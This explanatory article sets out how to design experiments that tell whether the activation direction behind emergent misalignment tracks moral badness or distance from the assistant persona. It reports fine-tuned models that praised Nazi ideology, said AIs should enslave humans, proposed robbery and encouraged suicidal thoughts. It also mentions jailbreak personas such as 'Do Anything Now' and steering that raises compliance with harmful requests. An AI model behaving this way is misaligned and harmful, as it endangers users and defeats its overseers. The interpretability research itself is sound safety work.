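# Separating moral valence from distance to the assistant persona: how to design and read the experiments

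## Why one misbehaviour direction can be read in two ways

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. To make a chatbot, a company trains the model further so that it continues a conversation in the voice of one character, a helpful AI assistant. In 2025 researchers reported that a little extra training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as false medical advice, can make a model behave badly on subjects far from medicine. They also found that when different kinds of bad answers cause this misbehaviour, the numbers the model computes as it writes often shift in roughly the same direction, called the misbehaviour direction.

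It is unclear whether the misbehaviour direction runs from good to bad or from the assistant to everyone else, because most of the bad examples that researchers use are also unlike the assistant.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model whose internals anyone can download. It has 48 layers, with 5,120 activations per token at each layer. Each list is a point in a 5,120-dimensional space, but two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic.

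A direction is an arrow in that space, usually scaled to length one, such as (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation onto the arrow measures how far the activation lies along it. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, so the activation (5, 0) has projection 3 and (5, 5) has projection 7. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.6. With thousands of dimensions, two random arrows are almost exactly at right angles. At 5,120 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 0.014 in absolute value.

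Researchers usually find a direction by taking a difference of means. Suppose a model's average activation is (4, 3) on cheerful answers and (1, 1) on gloomy ones. Subtracting gives (3, 2), a candidate for a "cheerfulness" direction. But if the cheerful answers were also longer, and the second number tracks length, the direction mixes mood with length, and you can't tell this from the subtraction alone. A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of text, however the researcher has labelled them.

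Two interventions test whether a direction matters for behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. If a weather report turns chirpy, the direction influences cheerfulness. Ablation removes the direction by subtracting each activation's projection along it. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 5) becomes (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. If the model can no longer write a cheerful birthday card, cheerfulness depended on that direction. Fine-tuning makes a more lasting change to the model itself by continuing its training on a small new dataset. For example, a firm might train a general model on a few thousand of its own support emails to get replies in the house style.

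### The default assistant persona

Before a model is trained as an assistant, it is pre-trained to predict the next token across a large body of text. Predicting what a person in a story will do requires some representation of that person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he wants himself. When a pre-trained model continued the story, David wrote a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only given his motives.

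Next, in post-training, the developer feeds the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and strengthens the helpful, accurate and harmless replies. This produces the default assistant persona, the character the model plays when nobody asks it to be someone else. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines this character from those the model already learned in pre-training, though they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this account explains.

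The selection of the assistant persona is not very firm. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, and it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from its default persona and asked again, it said it was Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer with over a decade of experience. Nothing about this new persona is wicked. A model can move away from the assistant persona without becoming bad, and a measure of badness should distinguish between the two changes.

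### Emergent misalignment and the shared direction

This misbehaviour was first found in models fine-tuned on computer code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and no warning about it. When they asked the model about other topics, it praised Nazi ideology, gave illegal advice and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. They used the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. These rates depend heavily on the questions, and Nadaf points out that the 20% falls to 6% on a wider set of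 48.

Fine-tuning on narrow data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o that researchers had fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, it proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The training data doesn't have to be harmful. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list training sets whose individual examples are innocuous, including statements of unusual aesthetic preferences and scatological answers. They write that the reason narrow data has such broad effects "remains contested".

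There is good evidence for a shared direction within a certain family of datasets. Nadaf took three models that other researchers had fine-tuned, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations, and measured how fine-tuning had shifted each model's activations. On an index of sharing where 1 means the same direction, the three shifts scored 0.90. Random modifications of matched size scored 0.11, which is the right baseline because the comparison itself creates some resemblance.

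Outside that family the agreement weakens. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) followed up a finding by Soligo and co-workers, who had subtracted the mean activation of a model's aligned answers from that of its misaligned ones and got cosines mostly above 0.8 across datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found a cosine of +0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Format explains part of this difference. In a Qwen model, when they rewrote the bad medical advice as computer code and kept its content, the new direction had a cosine of only +0.46 with the original. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its share of answers that were both misaligned and coherent from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised that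 share to 15.28%. It is therefore safest to use "the misbehaviour direction" as a name for what models trained on bad advice and ordinary chat have in common. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical and reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of any kind.

Li and colleagues found that the medical direction had a cosine of +0.80 with the direction from a model trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Bad taste in music isn't immoral, but it is unexpected from the assistant. This result does not prove that the direction tracks oddity, because researchers extract such a direction by contrasting misaligned answers with aligned ones. The comparison therefore included harm, even if the training data did not.

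### The "toxic persona" feature

The best-known candidate for what these models share comes from OpenAI. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks each activation down into a few active "features" from a set of 2.1 million, each with its own direction. The researchers ran GPT-4o on a set of test questions before and after fine-tuning it on wrong advice, ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, and kept 1,000 candidates. They then steered the model with each candidate to see which ones produced misaligned answers, and narrowed the list to the ten with the strongest effect.

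Feature 10, which controlled misalignment most strongly, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals reminiscing or villains in fan fiction. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned versions made them behave better. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison.

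This feature could be detecting bad character or distance from the assistant persona. OpenAI notes that in the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, the feature is most active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that ask the model to adopt an abnormal persona, such as "Do Anything Now". Such a persona is meant to misbehave, and it is also explicitly not the assistant. The other features in the top ten are no easier to interpret. Several concern sarcasm, and others respond to conflict in fan fiction, understatement, or first-person English prose. First-person prose is not obviously immoral, but it is very different from how an assistant normally writes.

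Harmful fine-tuning also makes open-weight models both worse behaved and less like the assistant. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four such models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakens features for the assistant's identity.

### Three readings and one confound

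On the valence reading, the misbehaviour direction encodes how morally bad or good the character or the conduct is. Villains and crooked advisers fall towards one end, and saints and the honest assistant towards the other, regardless of who is speaking. The natural evidence for this reading is the kinds of text that activate the toxic persona feature.

In the distance reading, the direction encodes how far the model is from its default assistant persona, regardless of whether the character it adopts is good or bad. A villain scores high because it is far from the assistant, and so does a ghost or a pirate. This would explain why first-person fiction appears among the potent features, and why assistant-identity features weaken as misalignment grows.

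The gate reading is a mixed view in which leaving the assistant persona makes harm possible and the new character's morals determine whether it occurs. It comes from an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who asked a model to play one of 275 roles, gave it a harmful request, and recorded how far it had moved along the Assistant Axis (the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean activation of many role-played characters). Models that stayed close to the assistant very rarely complied. Compliance rose further out, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, and the role mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon did more harm, which distance alone cannot explain. A pure valence account, however, has to explain why distance predicted compliance at all. One possible explanation is that many of the distant characters happen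 to be unsavoury.

The usual experiment subtracts a model's mean activations when it answers as itself from its mean activations when it answers as a villain. This cannot show which reading is right, because the villain is both bad and not the assistant. Consider a toy model with two coordinates, where the first records badness, the second records distance from the assistant, and the assistant is at (0, 0). The villain is at (5, 0) if only badness affects the activations, and at (0, 5) if only distance does. Real activations have no labelled coordinates, so in both cases the researcher finds an arrow of length five from the assistant to the villain. Adding more villains would make the estimate of the arrow more precise, but would not show which property it represents.

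Comparing good and bad answers from a single fine-tuned model does not separate the two readings either, because the good answers are also the ones the assistant would have given. Successful steering may not separate them either. A direction that adds malice will make a model misbehave, but so may a direction that only moves the model away from the assistant persona, if the personas that replace it are often unpleasant.

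Nadaf measured the overlap using a small set of directions, which he built by having the model read identical text twice, once as the words of a recklessly dangerous speaker and once as those of a careful one. These directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.565 with the assistant direction from Lu and colleagues, which is far above chance but well below 1. Blocking them during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, reducing the misaligned share of judged answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Blocking still prevented it after he removed the part that the directions shared with the assistant direction, which counts against the view that they capture only distance from the assistant persona. However, the result comes from one model, and the blocked model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, so blocking may have removed its capacity to play any bad character.

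All three readings assume that something like a character is behind the misbehaviour, which Li and colleagues doubt. In the models they fine-tuned, harmfulness fell as prompts became less similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.745 across four models. When they instructed the same models to be evil without fine-tuning them, the average was −0.082. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a wholesale switch to an evil persona. But their result concerns when the misbehaviour appears. A character that appears mainly on prompts similar to the training data would produce the same pattern, so the result leaves open what the direction encodes.

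### What turns on the answer

Developers would like to use such directions as alarms for misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though their test questions still showed no misalignment at that level. If the valence reading is right, such an alarm warns of bad character, whatever voice the model uses.

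If the distance reading is right, an alarm based on the misbehaviour direction will go off when a child asks for a bedtime story in a pirate's voice. It will stay silent when a model recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in the assistant's usual courteous tone, which is arguably the case a developer should worry about most. The alarm would still have some use, because drifting away from the assistant carries some risk. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its default persona while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged thoughts of suicide. But Anthropic notes in its summary of that research that only some of the distant personas go along with harmful requests, so a developer who treated every departure as a warning would flag many harmless characters.

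Under the gate reading, developers need two measurements, one to detect that the model has left the assistant persona and another to evaluate the persona that has replaced it. A single projection cannot provide both, so a developer who relied on one would need to know which it provided.

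## The design and what each reading predicts

A villain differs from the default assistant in both morals and character. A crossed design varies the two separately by combining good or bad conduct with either the assistant or another character, which gives four cells. It also adds a fifth cell for a character who is odd but morally neutral.

### The five cells

Suppose a user asks what to do with an elderly parent's savings. The good assistant gives sound advice in its usual voice. The harmful assistant keeps that voice and still calls itself an AI, but recommends putting everything into one risky scheme. The kind outsider is another character, such as a ship's cook, who gives sound advice in a cook's words. The cruel outsider is the same cook, but he enjoys ruining people and gives advice meant to ruin them. The neutral outsider is a cook who turns every subject into talk about the tides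 and is neither kind nor unkind.

Everything else should match across the cells, including the question and the length and layout of the answer. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) crossed two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one with assistant training and one without, with matched pairs of training sets: 6,000 insecure coding answers against 6,000 secure ones, and 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice against 7,049 good ones. Every cell used the same plain-text prompt template. With that template, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% in its usual chat format. Li and colleagues found that the format of the training data matters too. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, and kept the content, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. So if the cook answers in paragraphs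 and the assistant in bullet points, a difference between them may come from the format rather than from character.

Each cell also needs several wordings of every prompt. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard test questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged. The range of harmfulness scores for a fine-tuned model's answers to the same question then averaged 51.5 to 74.1 points out of 100, depending on the model.

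### What to measure

The main outcome is the projection on the misbehaviour direction, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Three behavioural outcomes go with it.

The free-form misalignment rate is the share of answers to open questions that a judge model scores as harmful in intent. These questions should be unrelated to the harm that defines the cell. A harmful assistant defined by bad financial advice will give bad financial advice, so the questions should test whether it also behaves badly when someone asks about, for example, marriage.

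Measuring compliance with a later harmful request requires a conversation of at least two turns. Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with 10 innocuous questions to get 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with each of 440 harmful requests. They measured the projection on the first turn and the harm on the second, so the two measurements came from different text. The request should come at the same point in every conversation, because a persona's effect can change as the conversation goes on. *Persistent Personas* (2025) reports that models with assigned personas at first followed harmful requests more often than models without one, but became more like the models without one over the conversation. The models with personas also refused harmless requests more often, so the test should include some harmless requests.

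For self-description, the researcher asks the character what it is, partly to check that the set-up worked. Lu and colleagues had a judge sort answers by whether the model took on the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI), or not at all. A model that says it is an AI doing an impression of a cook has not left the assistant persona. Discarding such answers can bias the sample, though, because models may refuse cruel roles more often than kind ones. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a model refusing an evil role assigned in its prompt. A strict filter could leave only the mildest villains, so a report should state how many answers the filter removed from each cell.

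Whether a model sees itself as an AI is a separate question from whether it sees itself as a well-behaved one. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and had each model choose which of two AI systems it resembled, one aligned and one misaligned. The models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned one in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries on 65–97% of the test questions. Both options described an AI, so neither choice shows that a model has stopped seeing itself as one.

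The table below gives the predictions. "Low" means close to the good assistant and "high" means close to the cruel outsider.

| Cell | Reading | Projection | Free-form misalignment | Later compliance | Calls itself an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good assistant | All three | Low | Low | Low | Yes |
| Harmful assistant | Valence | High | High | High | Yes |
| Harmful assistant | Distance | Low | Low | Low | Yes |
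| Harmful assistant | Gate | Low | Low | Low | Yes |
| Kind outsider | Valence | Low | Low | Low | No |
| Kind outsider | Distance | High | High | High | No |
| Kind outsider | Gate | Low | Low | Low | No |
| Neutral outsider | Valence | Low or middle | Low or middle | Low or middle | No |
| Neutral outsider | Distance | High | High | High | No |
| Neutral outsider | Gate | Low | Low | Middle | No |
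| Cruel outsider | All three | High | High | High | No |

The valence and distance readings are claims about what a direction encodes, so on their own they predict only the projection. The behavioural predictions also assume that a model behaves worse as its projection rises. That assumption is doubtful, because when Li and colleagues varied the wording of a question with random tokens, the correlation between the projection and the harmfulness of the answers ranged from −0.06 to +0.69 across three models. If a behavioural prediction fails but the projection comes out as expected, the assumption may be wrong and the reading may still be right.

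The gate reading has the opposite difficulty, because it is mainly a claim about behaviour. The table is based on the assumption that the misbehaviour direction registers harm only once a bad character has replaced the assistant. If the direction instead registers only the departure from the assistant, the projections would match the distance reading, and only the kind outsider's behaviour would reveal the gate. The neutral outsider's "middle" for later compliance is also a judgement call, because a character with no moral leanings has no particular wish to do harm and no particular reason to refuse.

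### Why two cells decide the matter

The usual experiment compares the good assistant with the cruel outsider, and all three readings predict the same result for those two cells. Their predictions differ for the harmful assistant and the kind outsider. A high score for the harmful assistant and a low score for the kind outsider would support the valence reading. The reverse would support the distance reading, and low scores for both would support the gate. High scores for both would fit none of the three and suggest that the direction responds to anything the default assistant would not normally write.

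The design needs both the harmful assistant and the kind outsider. A low score for the harmful assistant fits the distance and gate readings equally well, and a low score for the kind outsider fits the valence and gate readings equally well. Lu and colleagues' angel and demon, who were about equally far from the assistant but differed in how much harm they did, cover only the outsider half of the design.

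A supporter of the distance reading could object that an assistant that ruins its user has already left its persona, since harmlessness is part of the default character. The objection has some merit, because Lu and colleagues found that steering towards the assistant made models less likely to go along with harmful personas, and concluded that the assistant end of their axis partly encodes harmlessness. But if all harm counts as distance, no result could contradict the distance reading. The researcher therefore has to define distance without mentioning harm, for example by whether the speaker calls itself an AI and writes in the assistant's manner. Similarly, someone other than the person testing the valence reading should decide which outsiders are kind, before anyone computes a projection.

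### The regression model

A simple regression puts the readings in a form that data can reject:

p = a + bV + cD + eVD

Here p is the projection. V is 0 for good conduct and 1 for bad, and D is 0 for the assistant and 1 for an outsider, so VD is 1 only for the cruel outsider. The good assistant's expected projection is a. Bad conduct adds b when the assistant is speaking, and replacing the assistant with an outsider adds c when the conduct is good. The interaction e is the difference between the cruel outsider's expected projection and a + b + c.

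Each reading predicts that one of b, c and e is positive and the other two are zero. The positive one is b under the valence reading, c under the distance reading and e under the gate reading. A comparison between the default assistant and a villain estimates only the sum b + c + e.

The scores in this example are invented:

| | Assistant | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct | 0 | 1 |
| Bad conduct | 4 | 5 |

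The valence effect b is 4 − 0 = 4, the distance effect c is 1 − 0 = 1, and the interaction e is 5 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 0. The direction mostly tracks moral valence and, to a small extent, distance.

The coefficients depend on how the researcher codes the factors. Suppose the cruel outsider scores 5 and the other three combinations of valence and distance score 0. With the 0-and-1 coding, b and c are zero and e is 5, which is a pure gate. Many researchers code the two levels as −½ and +½, which makes b and c averages over the other factor. The same scores then give b = 2.5 and c = 2.5, and a reader who ignores the interaction could conclude that valence and distance contribute equally. Publishing the five cell means with the coefficients is safest.

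Interactions of this kind do occur. In an experiment from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, steering along one direction raised a judge's evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9 when the model was playing an evil character, but the rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, when it was playing the assistant, however strong the steering. At the same steering strength, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 95% for the evil character, but it also reached 45% for the assistant. A direction can therefore look like a gate on one outcome and much less like one on another, so there is reason to fit the statistical model to each outcome separately.

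### What the neutral outsider adds

The four crossed cells show that bad characters score higher than good ones, but not whether goodness lowers the score, badness raises it, or both. In the invented example, the kind cook scores 1 and the cruel cook 5. If the neutral cook scores 3, the direction is probably a two-sided scale from good to bad. If the neutral cook scores 1, like the kind cook, the direction measures only badness. A score near 5, like the cruel cook's, would mean the direction measures only the absence of kindness.

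The neutral outsider is useful only alongside the kind one. Suppose a study compared only the default assistant, at 0, with the neutral cook, at 3. In this example, distance accounts for 1 of the 3 points, and the other 2 appear because the assistant is kind and the cook is only neutral. Without a kind outsider for comparison, a reader would naturally attribute all 3 points to distance, since the cook has done nothing wrong.

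### Decisions to make before seeing the data

Models can produce thousands of answers quickly, which makes it easy to overstate the evidence. Suppose a researcher writes ten kind characters and collects 200 answers from each. That gives 2,000 answers, but a sample of only ten for a claim about kind characters in general. If the characters' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and each character's answers have a standard deviation of 2 around its true score, the standard error of the mean across the ten characters is about 0.32. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives 0.05, less than a sixth of the correct value. Collecting another 200 answers per character barely changes the correct standard error, whereas adding ten more characters lowers it to about 0.23.

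Psychologists call this mistake the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reanalysed brain-imaging studies that had drawn conclusions about faces or pictures in general from small sets of them. In most of the datasets, ignoring the differences between individual stimuli had inflated the test statistics by 50–200%. The paper's remedy was to give each stimulus its own term in the model. Here the regression needs a term for each character and a term for each question. A simpler method is to resample whole groups of related answers, using a ready-made function in *evalci*, a Python library for comparing evaluation results (Chandrahas, 2026). Chandrahas cites earlier work by Evan Miller in which the correct standard errors for language-model tests were sometimes more than three times the usual ones.

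Nadaf groups answers by prompt for the same reason. In one of his experiments, the result was significant when he counted individual test items (p = 0.033) but not when he counted groups of related prompts (p = 0.052).

For the assistant cells, the researcher cannot sample several default assistants because there is only one. The researcher can instead vary the instructions that produce it, as Lu and colleagues did with four neutral system prompts and a condition with no system prompt. For the harmful assistant, the type of harm is the natural thing to vary. If fine-tuning creates the cell, each training run is also a unit, so ten thousand answers from one fine-tuned model are still evidence about only one run.

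Each reading also predicts that certain coefficients are zero, but a non-significant result does not establish that, because the experiment may have been too small. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend equivalence testing. The researcher first states the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. The 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely inside the stated bounds. For example, if the estimate of c is 0.3, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.8, the researcher can say that distance has no meaningful effect if the bounds are ±1, but the same data are inconclusive if they are ±0.5. Because the choice of bounds can decide the result, the researcher has to make it before testing. If the valence effect is 4, bounds of ±1 seem defensible, because a distance effect smaller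 than 1 would hardly change which reading to prefer.

Narrower equivalence bounds require larger samples. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true effect is zero. A bound of half a standard deviation needs 70 cases in each group, and a bound of 0.3 standard deviations needs 191. Each case here is a character, so an experiment with a dozen characters per cell can't support a claim of "no effect" unless they score very much alike. Pairing reduces the number of characters needed to test the effect of morals among outsiders. If every cook appears in a kind version and a cruel one, about 35 pairs are enough for a bound of half a standard deviation of the differences.

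The unit of analysis also affects equivalence tests. In one of Nadaf's experiments, when he analyzed the data by groups of prompts instead of single items, the confidence interval extended beyond the bounds he had set in advance. He therefore reported finding no difference, but did not claim that there was none.

The layer is another choice to fix in advance. Testing an effect at all 48 layers of Nadaf's model at the 5% level would give a 91% chance of at least one false positive if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Li and colleagues report their main correlations at whichever layer gave the best one, but they also show that the pattern holds across many layers, which removes most of the concern about that result. A cleaner procedure is to choose the layer using one set of characters and test the effect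 there on another. The same applies to the direction. Drake and Eberstadt used held-out cross-validation, so they did not evaluate their direction on the answers used to build it, and Nadaf saved his to disk before he fine-tuned or tested any model.

Results also need to be reported separately for each model. Li and colleagues found a near-zero average correlation in models told to be evil, but the correlations for individual models were as different as −0.663 and +0.693.

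The last of these decisions is how to count incoherent answers. Most studies count an answer as misaligned only if a judge gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which keeps nonsense out of the misaligned count. Some then divide by the number of coherent answers, and others by the number of all answers. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated an earlier experiment, the misalignment rate was 6.6% of coherent answers and 4.8% of all answers. The gap can be much wider when an intervention damages the model. Nadaf found that steering beyond a certain strength lowered the misaligned share of all answers because so few remained coherent, even though 87% of the coherent ones were misaligned. Reporting both rates, and the coherent share in each cell, avoids the ambiguity.

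Four outcomes and three coefficients give twelve tests, and one of them may well come out significant by chance. Naming the projection as the main outcome in advance reduces this risk. Chandrahas adds that any correction for multiple tests should cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the final report.

### The cost of correlated factors

In a balanced design, half of the outsiders are cruel and half are kind, and the assistant's conduct is split the same way, so V and D are uncorrelated. Collections of existing characters are rarely balanced. If a study has 90 good assistant conversations, 10 harmful assistant conversations, 90 cruel outsiders and 10 kind outsiders, the correlation between V and D is 0.8.

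The regression can still separate the two effects, but the estimates depend heavily on the 20 unusual cases. A correlation of r multiplies the variance of the estimates of b and c by 1/(1 − r²). At 0.8 this is 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8, so confidence intervals are about 1.7 times as wide. The unbalanced study would need about 556 conversations to match the precision of a balanced one with 200. At a correlation of 0.95, the variance is more than ten times that of a balanced study of the same size.

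Some researchers replace the 0-and-1 labels with measured scores, such as a character's projections on a valence direction and on the Assistant Axis. These scores can be correlated even when the cells are balanced. If activations varied equally in all directions, scores on Nadaf's persona directions and on the assistant direction would correlate at 0.565, their cosine similarity, and the variance of the estimated effects would rise by a factor of about 1.5. Real activations vary unevenly, so each study should calculate the correlation from its own characters.

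Correlated scores cause a worse problem when one of them is noisy. If the valence scores are noisy and the distance scores are precise, the regression will attribute part of the effect of valence to distance, because the distance scores contain information about valence that the noisy scores lack. Collecting more data makes the biased estimates more precise but does not correct them.

### Other explanations to exclude

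Even a balanced design can mislead if the cells also differ in something else, most obviously tone, because cruel characters tend to sound harsh and kind ones warm. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes an example in which a user asked a model fine-tuned for warmth how to torture someone, and the model listed methods while promising to be there "every step of the way". A coder who went by tone would put that answer in the kind cell. V should therefore describe what the character does, and the characters should include some who are gruff but helpful and some who are charming but harmful. This mix also guards against judges that mark down rough language.

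Tone probably explains part of the misbehaviour direction but not most of it. Nadaf built a set of style directions from contrasts such as formal and casual speech, and made it as varied as his set of persona directions. The two sets overlapped by 0.182 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than the 0.0016 expected by chance, but this leaves about 82% of the persona directions outside the style ones.

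Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the data contain. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on secure code, which is harmless, and its average coherence fell from 98.8 to 45.6 out of 100. The version trained on insecure code scored 51.2. Without the secure-code version for comparison, readers could easily have blamed the insecure code for the incoherence. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training in general. Drake and Eberstadt found that this effect was large but not specific to misaligned models, and that its direction was almost at right angles to the misbehaviour direction. Every harmful fine-tune in the design therefore needs a harmless control, trained in the same way on matched data.

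A fine-tuned model may also lose some of its ability to keep characters distinct, which Costa and Vicente call persona-model collapse. The kind cook and the cruel cook might then give similar answers, and a small valence effect would reflect this damage rather than what the direction encodes. One way to check is to show judges the answers without the prompts and ask which character wrote each one. If they can't tell the two cooks apart, the cells no longer contain the characters the researcher intended to compare.

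## Measuring moral valence and distance from the assistant separately

The crossed design needs two scores for each character, one for how morally bad it is and one for how far it is from the default assistant. Each score is a projection onto a direction, so it depends on which two sets of text the researcher contrasted to get that direction.

### Building the distance direction

Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using the same steps each time:

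1. With help from another language model, they wrote a list of 275 roles, five system prompts for each role, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. One question asks how you view people who take credit for others' work.
2. The model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. It also gave 1,200 responses as its ordinary self.
3. A judge model removed responses in which the model had not taken on the role. A role needed at least ten usable responses to stay in.
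4. They averaged the activations over all the response tokens to get one point for each role, and one for the default assistant.
5. They averaged the points for the fully played roles and subtracted the result from the assistant's point.

The axis points from the average role towards the assistant. A character's distance score is the projection of A − x onto a, where A is the assistant's mean activation, x is the character's mean activation, and a is the axis scaled to length one. The assistant scores 0.

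The full procedure takes 330,000 role-played responses per model, but a much smaller one gives nearly the same axis. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) used 30 roles and 50 questions with Qwen3-32B. Its English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, almost as high as the 0.969 between two of the paper's own independent runs.

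The choice of roles matters more than their number. In the toy model, the first coordinate is badness, the second is distance and the assistant is at (0, 0). Suppose half the roles are kind outsiders at (0, 5) and half are cruel outsiders at (5, 5). The average role is then at (2.5, 5), so the axis from the assistant to the average role tilts towards badness. The cruel outsiders score 6.7 on this axis and the kind ones 4.5, although both have a distance coordinate of 5. Including equal numbers of kind and cruel roles doesn't remove the tilt, because the assistant is at the good end and the average of a balanced set is in the middle. Subtracting the assistant's position from the average position of the kind outsiders alone gives a cleaner distance direction.

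### Where the characters fall

Lu and colleagues also mapped the roles using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the roles vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. The first component ordered the roles in almost the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end. Bards were at the other end in Gemma and Llama, bohemians and tricksters in Gemma and Qwen, and ghosts and hermits in Llama. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end, and the Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with this component at each model's middle layer.

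The first component, the main way characters differ from the assistant, does not look like a moral scale, because bards and hermits are far from the assistant on it but aren't wicked. In Qwen, something closer to a moral scale appears on the third component, with caregivers, counsellors and healers at one end and hackers, smugglers and saboteurs at the other. Since the components are at right angles, a healer and a saboteur can be equally far from the assistant on the first and far apart on the third.

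This result is encouraging for anyone who wants two separate scores, but it comes from one model. Llama's third component runs from idealists and altruists to robots and mathematicians, and Gemma's separates solitary pursuits from sociable ones. Even in Qwen, the robot is at the same end as the saboteurs, and Lu and colleagues tentatively labelled the component "empathetic" to "blunt".

The choice of distance measure can also mix moral valence back into distance. In Llama, the five roles furthest out on the first component were the ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard. When Lu and colleagues instead ranked roles by cosine similarity to the default assistant's activation, the five least similar were the procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist and zealot, all of which are named for a fault. A study should therefore state which distance measure it used and check whether kind characters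 can score high on it.

### Why the usual "evil" direction mixes the two

The usual direction for valence is a persona vector, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The model answers the same questions under opposing system prompts, for example one describing an evil AI and one describing a helpful AI. A judge model removes answers that don't fit their prompt, and the researcher subtracts the mean activations of the helpful answers from those of the evil ones.

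The helpful AI is the default assistant, so this contrast has the same confound as comparing a villain with the assistant. With a cruel outsider in the evil role, it splits into two parts:

cruel outsider − good assistant = (cruel outsider − kind outsider) + (kind outsider − good assistant)

The first bracket is the change in morals with the speaker held fixed, and the second is the change of speaker with the morals held fixed. If the two brackets are equally long and at right angles, the usual direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it measures distance and valence equally well.

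An evil AI may be a smaller change from the assistant than a human villain, because it is still an AI. The size of the change depends on how the model plays the part. If it gloats about its plans for humanity, it no longer talks like the assistant, even though it still calls itself an AI.

### Cleaner contrasts for valence

The crossed design offers two better ways to get a valence direction: subtract kind outsiders from cruel outsiders, or subtract the good assistant from the harmful assistant. Both hold fixed whether the speaker is the assistant. If the cosine between the two directions is high, the model represents badness in much the same way whoever is speaking. If it is low, a direction built from outsiders may miss harm in the assistant's voice, so a low score for the harmful assistant on that direction would not be evidence for the distance reading.

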